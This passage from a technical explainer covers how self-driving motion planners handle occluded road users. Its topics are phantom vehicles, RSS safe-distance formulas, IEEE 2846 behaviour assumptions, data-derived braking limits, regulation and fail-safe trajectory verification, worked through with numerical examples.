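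The guarantee covers hidden vehicles that stay within those limits on speed, heading and acceleration. It also relies on drivers obeying traffic rules, because the program leaves out lanes whose drivers have to give way. The guarantee therefore does not cover a driver who runs a stop sign from behind a building, or any pedestrian.

### Three simulated junctions

Orzechowski and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on real German junctions. The ego vehicle had a target speed of 9 m/s (20 mph) and perfect sensors with a range of 50 m.

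In the first scenario, the vehicle approached a T-junction to join a road with a 14 m/s speed limit. A shipping container hid traffic coming from one side until the vehicle was about 2 m from the lane. Without phantoms, the vehicle kept its speed for 2.1 s, saw an approaching car and braked as hard as it could. That was too late to prevent a collision unless the other driver reacted in time. With phantoms, it slowed down early enough to stop and give way. If the road had been clear, it could have joined after slowing to about 2.4 m/s, roughly 5 mph.

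The second scenario was a crossroads without traffic lights, where a house hid the road whose traffic had priority. No other vehicle was there, but the ego vehicle still slowed considerably before crossing. Orzechowski and colleagues consider this appropriate for such a dangerous layout and note that the real junction has traffic lights.

In the third, a moving vehicle crossed in front of the ego vehicle and hid the same road. The ego vehicle slowed down more than it had for the house alone. Part of this slowing was unnecessary, because the sensors had scanned some of the lane just before the other vehicle blocked it, but the program reset to the full range of phantom states at each step.

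A program that keeps track of hidden space can avoid that waste. It starts with every place a hidden vehicle could have been a moment ago, works out where the vehicle could have gone since, and removes any space the sensors now show is empty. Suppose a 30 m stretch of lane was clear one second ago and a truck now hides it. At a top speed of 12.1 m/s, another vehicle could have entered only about the first 12 m, so the remaining 18 m must still be empty. The guarantee is just as strong, provided the earlier observation was correct.

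### Slowing down before the view closes

In all three scenarios, the vehicle fell back on its braking manoeuvre even when no other traffic was present. The planner checked whether its next move was safe but didn't account for how much the vehicle would be able to see further on.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* combines two predictions. The likely prediction assumes that visible vehicles keep their speed and no hidden vehicles emerge. The conservative prediction covers everywhere that visible and hidden vehicles could be, within stated limits. The planner builds a tree of possible speeds for the next 5 s. It discards any branch that would cause a collision under the likely prediction, or from which the vehicle could no longer brake safely under the conservative one. It then chooses the branch with the smoothest ride and the speed closest to its target. The planner also estimates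 how far the sensors will see from each future position, so it can start slowing before the view gets shorter.

The test simulated a one-lane road over a hill crest. The vehicle started at 14 m/s with a target of 15 m/s and could brake at up to 5 m/s². Its view shrank from 50 m to 15 m as it approached the top. Hidden vehicles could be stationary or travelling forwards at up to 20 m/s, and could brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In one run the road was clear, and in the other a vehicle was stopped beyond the crest.

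| Planner | Clear road | Stationary vehicle beyond the crest |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden vehicles | Stays close to its target speed | Can't stop in time |
| Same planner with a separate safety check | Brakes hard after 2 s, then speeds up sharply until the check intervenes again | Stops just in time |
| Combined planner | Slows down in advance | Stops in time |

The paper presents the results as curves of speed and acceleration and gives no travel times, but its settings show roughly how much the vehicle has to slow. With 15 m of view, a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 5 m/s², the highest speed v from which it can stop satisfies

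0.2v + v²/10 = 15,

which gives about 11.3 m/s, or 25 mph. From the target speed of 15 m/s, it would need 25.5 m. Any planner with the same guarantee has to respect that limit at the crest. The combined planner reaches it more gently.

This was a small test, with one simulated hill and perfect perception. A crest is also an easy kind of occlusion because its location is on the map, the vehicle has to watch only one direction, and it soon gets past. On a city street, a hidden road user, possibly on foot, could emerge from any gap between parked cars.

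### Passing parked cars

Suppose a pedestrian steps out between two parked cars, and the ego vehicle can see them only once they are level with the cars' outer sides. If the vehicle is at least its stopping distance away, it can stop. If it is closer, it can keep going, and its front will be past the pedestrian within the time it takes to drive one stopping distance at constant speed. For a speed v, a delay t and braking a, that time is

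t + v/(2a).

A pedestrian who takes longer than this to cross the gap between the parked cars and the vehicle's path can't end up in front of it. For a gap of width g, the planner can therefore guarantee that there will be no frontal collision only if it assumes that the phantom moves no faster than

g / (t + v/(2a)).

The table uses the earlier half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s².

| Speed of the ego vehicle | Fastest phantom, 1 m gap | Fastest phantom, 2 m gap |
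|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.2 m/s | 2.4 m/s |
| 15 mph | 1.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 20 mph | 0.9 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| 30 mph | 0.7 m/s | 1.4 m/s |

To pass parked cars at 30 mph with a 1 m gap, the planner has to assume that anyone who emerges will move at no more than about half of normal walking pace. This is hard to defend because people who step out between cars usually walk at normal pace or faster. If the planner assumes 1.4 m/s, the vehicle has to slow to about 7 mph beside every parked car that could hide somebody. The formula also leaves out people who walk into the side of the vehicle, and including them would require the planner to assume that hidden pedestrians move even more slowly.

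Moving over helps more than slowing down. Doubling the gap doubles the phantom speed that the vehicle can safely allow for, while slowing from 30 to 15 mph raises it by about half. At 30 mph with a 2 m gap, the vehicle is just about safe from someone who steps out at a normal walking pace. But a narrow street may not have room for the extra metre, and moving over may bring the vehicle closer to oncoming traffic.

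At normal driving speeds, neither measure can cover a running child. A vehicle with a 2 m gap would have to drive at about 5 mph to allow for a phantom that runs at 3 m/s. A child running at that speed crosses a 1 m gap in a third of a second, before the brakes take effect, so no speed is low enough for the guarantee. In Santa Monica, 16 mph would probably have been enough because the girl happened to emerge while the vehicle still had several metres to brake, but a guarantee has to cover a child who emerges at the worst possible moment.

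A planner could vary the phantom's assumed speed with the surroundings. Beside a line of parked cars outside a school at drop-off time, it could allow for a running child and drive very slowly. On an empty street at night, it could pass parked cars at 30 mph on the assumption that nobody will step out. The vehicle would then have no guarantee of avoiding a collision with the occasional person who does, and would have to rely on braking once it saw them.

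## Deciding which behaviour may be ruled out

A planner that assumes nobody will run out from between parked cars has ruled out something that people sometimes do. In dense traffic, every planner has to make assumptions of this kind. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a multi-lane highway. If a neighbour 1 m to the side swerves towards it with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², the gap closes in 0.63 s, barely longer than the half-second delay in the earlier braking examples. The surrounded car cannot guarantee that it will avoid such a collision, and a vehicle that was never allowed into this position could not drive on public roads.

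### Physical limits, lawful behaviour and foreseeable behaviour

Suppose the ego vehicle has a green light, and another car is approaching on the crossing road at 13.4 m/s, 30 m from its stop line. If the planner rules out only physically impossible behaviour, it has to allow for the driver running the red light. The ego vehicle then has to wait until the other car has stopped or passed, and on a busy road it might wait through the whole green phase.

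Under *legal safety*, the planner assumes that other road users obey traffic rules. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) traces the concept to a 2013 paper by Vanholme and colleagues about highways shared by human drivers and autonomous vehicles. *Using online verification* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines it as never causing an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. Pek and colleagues tested a program that checks planned paths against this standard, using critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. The ego vehicle carried out only safe paths, even when the planner proposing them did not account for other road users. As Inverse points out, the method doesn't protect against illegal behaviour, such as deliberately driving into traffic.

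At the junction, a planner that uses legal safety can treat the way as clear while the other driver is still able to stop. If the other car can brake at 8 m/s², SPOT's default limit for motor vehicles, its driver can still stop until the car is 11.2 m from the line. After that, SPOT can drop the assumption that the driver will stop, as it does for pedestrians who can no longer stop at the kerb. But the other car will cross the line 0.84 s later, and an ego vehicle at the same speed needs 2.4 s to stop.

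The third option is to allow for *reasonably foreseeable* behaviour, including common violations. The planner might allow for drivers running a light just after it turns red, but not 20 seconds later. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), predictors can use traffic rules to narrow their forecasts and to anticipate when road users will break those rules. Somebody still has to decide how common a violation must be before the planner allows for it.

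### A following distance with a proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems. The model turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules. A vehicle must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must yield to avoid a collision even when it has priority, and take care where its view is limited. It must also avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

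For the first rule, they calculate the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)}

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes time ρ to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than B. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

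Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The ego vehicle is behind, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and braking of at least 4 m/s². The car ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s². The required gap is

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m,

or about two seconds of driving.

If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops in 20 m rather than 25 m, and the ego vehicle needs a gap of 45.4 m. At 40.4 m, the ego vehicle is no longer guaranteed to avoid a collision. If it accelerates during the response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the stopped car at about 6.3 m/s (14 mph). It can still avoid a collision if it holds its speed during the response time and then brakes at 7 m/s², because it then stops in 38.6 m and has 60.4 m available.

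Doubling the response time to 1 s also increases the required gap in the original example, to 56.5 m. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to driving software that runs partly outside the vehicle, where communication delays could lengthen the response time.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) provides a computer-checked proof that cars following the distance rule don't collide if the assumed limits hold, but the proof can't show that a real driver will stay within them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the ego vehicle can't determine how hard the car ahead can brake. Assuming unlimited braking would mean treating that car as already stationary and leaving 65.4 m in this example. They therefore want regulators to set reasonable values for the limits.

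*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how hard it is to choose the assumed braking limits. Most vehicles aren't designed to brake harder than 9.8 m/s², but some can, for example after an owner fits better brakes or tyres. The ego vehicle may also brake less well than expected because of worn tyres, wet brakes, ice or a downhill slope. Limits that covered an icy hill would make the vehicle far too cautious on a dry, flat road. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into small groups, each with its own limits. The vehicle then has to recognise which group applies, and the safety guarantee fails if it chooses wrongly.

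Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula, which is based only on where the two cars stop. The original proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car's guaranteed minimum. If the ego vehicle instead brakes at 8 m/s² behind a lorry that can manage only 4 m/s², with the other values unchanged, the formula gives a safe distance of zero because the ego vehicle would stop well before the lorry. But the ego vehicle gets closer during the response time and for a moment afterwards, so it needs about 1.9 m to avoid a collision. Koopman and colleagues add a second condition to cover this case.

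### Pedestrians and hidden road users

For pedestrians, RSS bases its assumptions on who has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give pedestrians priority on a typical residential street. In their example, a standing pedestrian may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² for half a second and then brakes at 2 m/s². The pedestrian covers 0.5 m, so the ego vehicle must be able to stay at least that far away. The example leaves out a pedestrian who starts walking and doesn't stop. For a pedestrian running at 2.7 m/s, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a distance of 15 m, but the same values produce only about 5 m.

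On a road where vehicles have priority, the ego vehicle may assume that people on the pavement will stay there. It may assume the same of a person waiting at a red pedestrian signal. If that person steps out while the vehicle can still stop in time, it must brake. If they step out too close for it to stop and it hits them, then under the model, the vehicle is not responsible. The vehicle may therefore pass them at normal speed.

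The planner assumes maximum speeds for hidden road users based on the road layout and who has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow it to assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car won't run into the vehicle's path. The vehicle then doesn't have to slow to walking pace beside every parked car, but the safety guarantee no longer covers a child who does run out.

The ego vehicle may also assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from anything hidden in front of it. If that car instead swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, the ego vehicle might be unable to stop in time, and by the model's definition neither vehicle in the resulting collision would necessarily be responsible. To allow for this at 30 m/s, the ego vehicle would need a gap of about 45 m, even if it braked at 10 m/s² with no response delay. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that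 highway drivers often leave much less.

### The IEEE standards

In April 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, published standard 2846-2022, which defines a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers have to consider in their safety models (IEEE, 2022). An overview that IEEE prepared in January 2022 defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

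The overview lists seven driving situations, including following another road user, driving alongside one and approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each situation, developers have to set limits on the properties of movement that affect safety. For a vehicle ahead, the relevant property is how hard it may brake. For one alongside, the properties include sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. In other situations, they include forward speed and acceleration, how quickly a road user can turn, and how far they may drift from side to side.

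Some of the situations in the standard include illegal behaviour, such as a pedestrian or driver ignoring a signal, so it covers more than legal safety does. But the standard gives no values for its limits, such as the maximum braking rate β_max. Developers choose these values, so two companies can consider the same list of properties and still assume very different limits on how pedestrians behave.

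IEEE (2025) published a companion document, recommended practice 3321-2024, in April 2025. It describes ways to identify which situations apply, choose and validate values, and update assumptions as a situation develops, but it doesn't prescribe the values.

IEEE's working group states that the 2846-2022 standard doesn't cover prediction and perception errors or guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE has approved an amendment, 2846a-2025, with a nearly identical scope that repeats both statements. A developer could therefore consider every property the standard requires and still have a predictor that wrongly assigns almost no probability to a pedestrian stepping into the road.

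### Assumed limits and recorded driving

One way to choose the limits is to measure how road users behave. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) did this for four situations from the IEEE standard, using almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, Germany. They took the highest value in each situation as the limit. The table compares some of their values with SPOT's defaults. Their values for pedestrians and cyclists come from people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

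| Property | SPOT's default limit | Highest value in Aachen |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's speed | 2.0 m/s | 8.24 m/s |
| Pedestrian's forward acceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 6.45 m/s² |
| Cyclist's speed | 12.0 m/s | 13.13 m/s |
| Cyclist's braking | 3.5 m/s² | 4.54 m/s² |
| Braking of the car ahead | 8.0 m/s² | 2.01 m/s² |

The fastest pedestrian was moving at more than four times SPOT's default limit. That is sprinting speed, so the value could come from someone running, a tracking error or a person on a scooter labelled as a pedestrian. Certad and colleagues don't say which. IEEE's overview has a similar problem, because the highest pedestrian speeds it lists from earlier studies range from 1.8 m/s, for walking in a laboratory, to 12.4 m/s, about as fast as any human has ever run.

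The value for cars is too low because the recordings, which contained 328 cases of one car following another, apparently included no emergency braking. If an engineer entered 2.01 m/s² as the front car's maximum braking in the RSS example, the required gap would be zero. A maximum from a short recording can include a measurement error and also miss the rare behaviour that matters most, such as emergency braking.

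de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, start instead from how often drivers may exceed the limits. They used 63 hours of driving on urban roads, rural roads and highways, in which the car ahead slowed down 1,300 times. They fitted a probability distribution to these cases and found limits that the traffic should exceed only at a chosen rate.

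| Cases outside the limits | Limit on average braking, first method | Limit on average braking, second method |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 3.01 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
| Once in 100 hours | 5.41 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |

The first method fits a smooth distribution to all the data, including the cars' speeds, while the second fits a curve only to the hardest 10% of braking. Their estimates differ by about 2 m/s² for events that happen once in 100 hours, partly because 63 hours of data contain hardly any such events. Both estimate average braking over the whole manoeuvre, so peak braking would be higher.

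The choice of rate affects other limits too. For cars that cut in ahead of the ego vehicle, de Gelder and Op den Camp found that the smallest foreseeable gap was 3.1 m for a rate of once in 10 hours and 0.9 m for a rate of once in 100 hours.

If other road users exceed an assumed limit once in 100 hours of driving, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would meet such a case about 100 times a day. Most of these cases would do no harm, because the ego vehicle would have room to spare or could brake harder than its guaranteed minimum. But if exceeding a limit could lead to a serious collision, an operator would have to choose a far lower rate and would need far more data to estimate that limit.

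### What regulators require

A UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which took effect in 2021, requires that the system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", as de Gelder and Op den Camp explain. The regulation doesn't set a rate above which an event counts as foreseeable. A collision counts as preventable if a skilled and attentive human driver would have avoided it in simulation. De Gelder and Op den Camp's own model of such a driver reacts in 0.92 s on average and brakes at up to 6 m/s².

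Under this test, the system may still have to avoid a collision caused by another driver's violation. If drivers often cut in too closely and an attentive human could avoid the resulting collision, the system has to avoid it too.

In its January 2022 overview, IEEE found only two numerical assumptions in existing regulation. One was a German provision that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². A developer who used that value would need the 45.4 m gap from the RSS example. The other was in the UN lane-keeping regulation, which classifies braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. That figure applies to the automated vehicle's own braking, so it is at most indirect evidence of the regulation's assumptions about other road users.

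German law also sets a general duty. The country's 2021 road traffic amendment requires automated vehicles to obey traffic rules and to have an accident-prevention system designed to avoid and reduce damage. This duty makes no exception for damage that another road user causes. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), who quote the amendment in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, note that applying this duty requires a way to determine which collisions were avoidable.

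A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The new regulation is number 185 and covers vehicles from cars to buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). According to the security company AUTOCRYPT, in *The UN GTR for ADS*, the UN's technical regulation for automated driving requires vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent human driver and to prevent deaths and injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. People can still disagree about what is foreseeable under this wording.

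Regulators also limit how cautious a vehicle may be. The draft of the new UN regulation included a rule against unreasonable disruption of traffic, so a developer couldn't meet its requirements by having the vehicle assume the worst of every road user and stay stopped. GlobalAutoRegs describes guidance from May 2026 clarifying that normal interactions, such as joining from a slip road, don't count as disruption.

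In the United States, NHTSA's inquiry into the Santa Monica collision also depends on how much caution to expect from a vehicle that was travelling within the speed limit.

### Fault and harm

With RSS, an engineer can prove that an ego vehicle won't be responsible for a collision, provided its measurements are correct and it follows the rules. Mobileye's researchers defined the responsible party as whoever broke those rules, so the proof shows that the vehicle won't be at fault under their definition, but doesn't limit how many people the vehicle could hit.

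The choice of which behaviour to rule out matters most for people who are likely to break the rules, such as children who run into the road without looking. They may be at particular risk because drivers don't expect them. If the planner assumes that children will stay on the pavement, the vehicle may pass too fast to stop when one runs out.

The numerical limits also affect who is at fault. Suppose the driver ahead brakes at 9 m/s² for a child, and the ego vehicle hits that car from behind. Under RSS, the driver ahead is responsible if the braking limit is 8 m/s², because they braked harder than it allows, but not if the limit is 10 m/s². A developer who chose the lower value could keep a shorter gap and shift responsibility for some collisions to other people. This is a good reason for regulators to set the values, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose.

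Defenders of RSS reply that any usable method has to rule out some behaviour. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that human drivers don't expect the car ahead to brake like a race car, and that a vehicle that planned for such braking would be safe but not very useful, and would disrupt traffic and annoy other drivers. The paper presents the limits on assumed behaviour as a balance between safety and usefulness that can differ between cultures.

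Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) requires a vehicle to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. When an object suddenly appears in its path, for example, the vehicle must swerve into the next lane if that lane is clear, even if this breaks a rule about lane markings. A road user's mistake doesn't entitle the vehicle to hit them. In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, the woman was crossing outside a crosswalk, but she was on the road early enough for the car to stop, so RSS would have required it to brake.

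This works well when the vehicle can see the violation in time, but less well when someone emerges at close range, because the rule doesn't require the vehicle to slow down beforehand for behaviour it was allowed to rule out.

The duty to avoid an accident also depends on a prediction. To find an evasive manoeuvre, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the other road user will keep accelerating or braking at their current rate, and will stay stopped if they brake to a halt. Someone who has broken a rule may not behave so predictably. If a cyclist who has run a red light suddenly brakes on seeing the ego vehicle, a swerve planned to pass behind the cyclist could cause the collision it was meant to avoid.

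## Keeping a safe fallback for every plan

If the planner works out a swerve only after a cyclist has run a red light, the swerve depends on a prediction of what the cyclist will do next. The vehicle can avoid this by preparing an escape maneuver in advance and checking that it is safe whatever the cyclist does within stated limits on speed and acceleration. As long as that maneuver remains available, the vehicle can plan its driving around the likely forecast.

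A *fail-safe trajectory* is a planned escape that ends in a safe state, often a standstill, and avoids any space that other road users could occupy in the worst case along the way. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Magdici and Althoff, describes a planner that bases its path on the most probable movements of other vehicles and always keeps a fail-safe emergency stop available.

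### The verification cycle

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, put the check in a separate layer of software between the planner and the controller. They argue that nobody could test every traffic situation before the vehicle drives. With ten other vehicles, five lanes and only 20 possible values for each variable, they count about 10⁸² situations. Their layer examines only the current one, and repeats these steps in every planning cycle:

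1. It computes the worst-case occupancy of every detected road user, given limits on their motion and the assumption that they obey certain traffic rules.
2. It takes the first part of the trajectory that the planner intends to drive and attaches a fail-safe trajectory to the end of it.
3. It checks that the combined path never touches a worst-case occupancy.
4. If the path passes, the vehicle drives the first part and the cycle starts again. If no path passes, the vehicle carries out the last fail-safe trajectory that did.

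Formally, the path passes if

O_ego(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅ for every t from 0 to t_h.

Here O_ego(t) is the area the ego vehicle could occupy at time t, with an allowance for sensor noise, disturbances and imperfect steering. O_others(t) combines the worst-case occupancies of all other road users, and t_h is the time at which the path ends, 4 or 5 s ahead in the paper's tests.

Beyond the first part of the intended trajectory, the planner can use a more optimistic prediction, which for Pek and colleagues is that other vehicles keep their speed. If they applied the worst case to the whole trajectory, the regions that other vehicles could occupy would keep growing and could soon block the road. Many plans that fail such a check become safe a moment later, when new measurements rule out some of the movements the other vehicles could have made.

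Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 13.4 m/s, checks its plan every 0.2 s and can brake at 7 m/s². A pedestrian could step into its lane 30 m ahead, so the fail-safe trajectory has to stop short of that point. Stopping takes 12.8 m and one more cycle at full speed takes 2.7 m, so the check passes if at least 15.5 m are left. The vehicle passes six checks without slowing. At the seventh, only 13.9 m are left, so it carries out the braking manoeuvre planned at the sixth and stops 1.1 m short. If the pedestrian has walked away from the kerb by then, the vehicle drives on without having braked. The example leaves out the delay before the brakes take effect, which a real program has to include in the fail-safe trajectory.

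The layer looks for the latest point at which the fail-safe trajectory can begin, because this gives the vehicle more time to find its next safe plan. It then computes the manoeuvre by convex optimisation, which software can do quickly and reliably. The calculation penalises hard acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). Comfort matters even in a fallback because the vehicle may start one and then abandon it when it finds a new safe plan.

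### Why the old fallback stays safe

The proof that this works shows by induction that the vehicle has a safe fallback at the start, and that having one in any cycle guarantees one in the next. If a check succeeds, a new fail-safe trajectory replaces the old one. If it fails, the rest of the old one is still safe, because the earlier check covered everything the other road users could have done since. *SanDRA* relies on such a proof from Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues (2020) write one out for a highway planner in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving*.

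The induction holds only if the vehicle starts in a safe state. A parked vehicle does, but a vehicle may not if the software takes over at speed, 5 m behind a lorry. In *SanDRA*'s simulations, the ego vehicle often began too close to the car ahead and had to brake before it could do anything else.

The fail-safe trajectory must also end in a state that stays safe. Brüdigam and colleagues require the ego vehicle to be fully in one lane, pointing straight along it, and either stationary or slower than the vehicle in front. From there it can brake safely to a standstill if it can brake at least as hard as the vehicle in front. The proof counts a stationary vehicle as safe because it assumes that drivers behind will obey the rules and not run into it, so it does not cover collisions like those in which motorcyclists hit Zoox test vehicles from behind.

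The old trajectory is guaranteed to stay safe only if the sensors have detected every relevant road user, the other road users keep to the assumed motion limits and traffic rules, and the ego vehicle's brakes and tyres perform as its model predicts. If another driver exceeds those limits, the ego vehicle may still avoid a collision, but the proof no longer applies.

Computer failure is easier to guard against. Pek and colleagues store the last verified trajectory in a separate backup memory, so the vehicle can still follow it if the hardware that computes new trajectories fails.

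### Two scenes and a planner that ignored traffic

Pek and colleagues tested the cycle on a highway scene from a public benchmark and a city scene that BMW had recorded. They assumed that vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s² and pedestrians at no more than 0.6 m/s².

On the highway, the ego vehicle followed another car at 23 m/s, with a slower car just ahead in the next lane. The fail-safe trajectory led onto the shoulder in case the slower car cut in. The computation took 16 ms: 11 ms to predict the occupancies, 4 ms to plan the fail-safe trajectory and 1 ms to check it.

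In the city, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s crossed against a red light in front of the ego vehicle, which was travelling at 13.8 m/s. The vehicle avoided the pedestrian by following its fail-safe trajectory. The computation took 14 ms, with the same three steps taking 5, 8 and 1 ms.

Both times are short enough for a planner that updates several times a second, even on the 1.4 GHz processor used here. But the scenes contained only three other cars and one pedestrian, and two scenes are too few to estimate how often the vehicle would need its fallback in ordinary traffic.

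*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* reports that a layer of this kind kept even a planner that took no account of other road users to safe paths. According to *The accident preventers*, an article from the team's university, the Technical University of Munich, the tests used a simulation built from drives recorded in Munich. The program calculated three to six seconds ahead, and its emergency manoeuvres could involve accelerating as well as braking. BMW helped fund the research.

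The unaware planner took no account of the danger, so it is a good test of whether the layer works independently. A usable vehicle would need a better planner, because this one would presumably keep proposing paths through other cars and the vehicle would keep falling back on emergency manoeuvres. TUM quotes Matthias Althoff, who led the research, as saying that the layer did not reduce driving performance, but the article gives no figures.

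The group's tests in real BMWs were more modest, since only the slow car-park drive used a stored fallback live.

### Planning both branches together

A layer that adds a fallback after the planner has chosen a path can accept or reject that path, but it can't improve it. The vehicle may therefore drive normally until the last safe moment and then brake hard. *Contingency planning* avoids this by choosing the normal path and the fallback together. The two share a first segment and then separate, so the planner can adjust the shared segment to make the fallback gentler. The hill-crest planner, which slowed before the crest limited its view, used the same idea for hidden vehicles.

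Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, set this up as one optimisation problem. In simplified form, the planner chooses a normal path A and a fallback path B so as to

minimise (1 − w)·J(A) + w·J(B),

subject to four conditions:

- A and B start from the ego vehicle's present state.
- A avoids the predicted position of every other vehicle.
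- B avoids everywhere those vehicles could be within the assumed limits.
- A and B are identical until the branching time τ.

The penalty J rises with abrupt movement and with departures from the desired speed and lane. The weight w sets how much a smooth and quick fallback counts relative to a smooth and quick normal path. B must avoid the other vehicles' regions whatever the weight, so a small w makes the fallback harsher but does not remove it.

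The branching time determines how long one path has to suit both outcomes. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 15 m/s, and a car waiting 30 m ahead may pull out. Path A drives past and path B stops. With τ = 0.4 s, the vehicle can hold its speed for 6 m and still stop in the remaining 24 m by braking at

15² / (2 × 24) ≈ 4.7 m/s².

With τ = 0.9 s, the autonomous vehicle would have to brake at 6.8 m/s². If τ is 1.6 s and its braking limit is 7 m/s², it can't hold its speed through the shared segment, so it has to start slowing now, even if the other car never moves.

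Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. Their planner looks 4 s ahead in steps of 0.08 s. The vehicle drove more assertively with a shared segment of up to ten steps (0.8 s). With 20 steps (1.6 s) or more, it often slowed until the other driver's intention was clear. They used five steps in their main tests.

### Reachable sets learned during the drive

How cautious path B has to be depends on the limits assumed for other vehicles, which Yang and colleagues' program learns during the drive. For each nearby car, the program records the accelerations it has observed and keeps a small ellipse that contains them all. It computes the car's reachable set by assuming that future accelerations will stay inside the ellipse. When a new acceleration falls outside, the program enlarges the ellipse.

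One experiment compared five planners on a cut-in based on recorded highway traffic. A car two lanes away began to change lanes, paused, and then moved across just as the autonomous vehicle arrived. Each planner drove 33 runs, three at each of 11 starting distances.

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Smallest gap | Average speed | Peak sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both branches use predicted positions only | 27% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s | 3.2 m/s³ |
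| Single path, constant-velocity forecast | 18% | 0.35 m | 20.2 m/s | 3.8 m/s³ |
| Fallback branch assumes up to 3 m/s² | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s | 7.1 m/s³ |
| Single path, learned reachable sets | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.3 m/s | 10.2 m/s³ |
| Fallback branch uses learned reachable sets | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s | 3.1 m/s³ |

The new planner, in the last row, was only 3% slower on average than the version that relied on predicted positions, and it had no collisions. The planner in the fourth row used similar learned sets but a single path that had to avoid them throughout, and the vehicle was much slower and swerved more abruptly. This suggests that the separate branch helps, but the two planners also used different optimisation methods, so the branch may not account for the whole difference.

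The computation took 34 ms on average, within the 80 ms step. In a simulated junction where an oncoming car suddenly turned across the ego vehicle's path, the new planner stayed at least 0.55 m away, while both planners without reachable sets collided. Yang and colleagues also tested the program on one-tenth-scale model cars, where a car running it overtook another that was steering erratically.

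The guarantee is weaker than it looks from the zeros in the table. Yang and colleagues deliberately set the program's initial limits on other cars' acceleration too low, at 0.2 m/s² for speeding up or braking and 0.1 m/s² sideways. Leaving out measurement error, those limits allow a car to be at most 0.4 m ahead of or behind its constant-velocity position after 2 s. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² would be 6 m behind it. The program enlarges the region it allows for the car only after it has measured the braking. Regions based on a car's recent motion missed the start of a turn for the same reason.

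The proof for normal driving holds only if the gap between two such enlargements is longer than the planning horizon (4 s in the tests), so it doesn't cover the moment when a driver does something new. Starting with an ellipse that already contains the hardest plausible braking would cover that moment, but the planner would then behave more like the one in the third row, which averaged 15.8 m/s.

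### Accepting risk in the plan but not in the fallback

Brüdigam and colleagues combine a planner that accepts some risk with a fail-safe trajectory based on fixed limits. The planner uses *stochastic model predictive control*. It assigns probabilities to other vehicles' movements and looks for an efficient path that has at least a chosen probability of staying outside a safety area around each vehicle. This probability was 80% in the main tests. The risk of a collision is lower than this figure suggests because the safety area is larger than the vehicle and the program replans every 0.2 s.

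In each cycle, the program does one of three things:

- If it finds an efficient plan, and a fail-safe trajectory exists from where the first 0.2 s of that plan would lead, it drives those 0.2 s and stores the new fallback.
- If it finds no efficient plan but does find a fail-safe trajectory from its present position, it drives the first step of that trajectory.
- If it finds no new fail-safe trajectory, it drives the next step of the stored one, even if an efficient plan is available.

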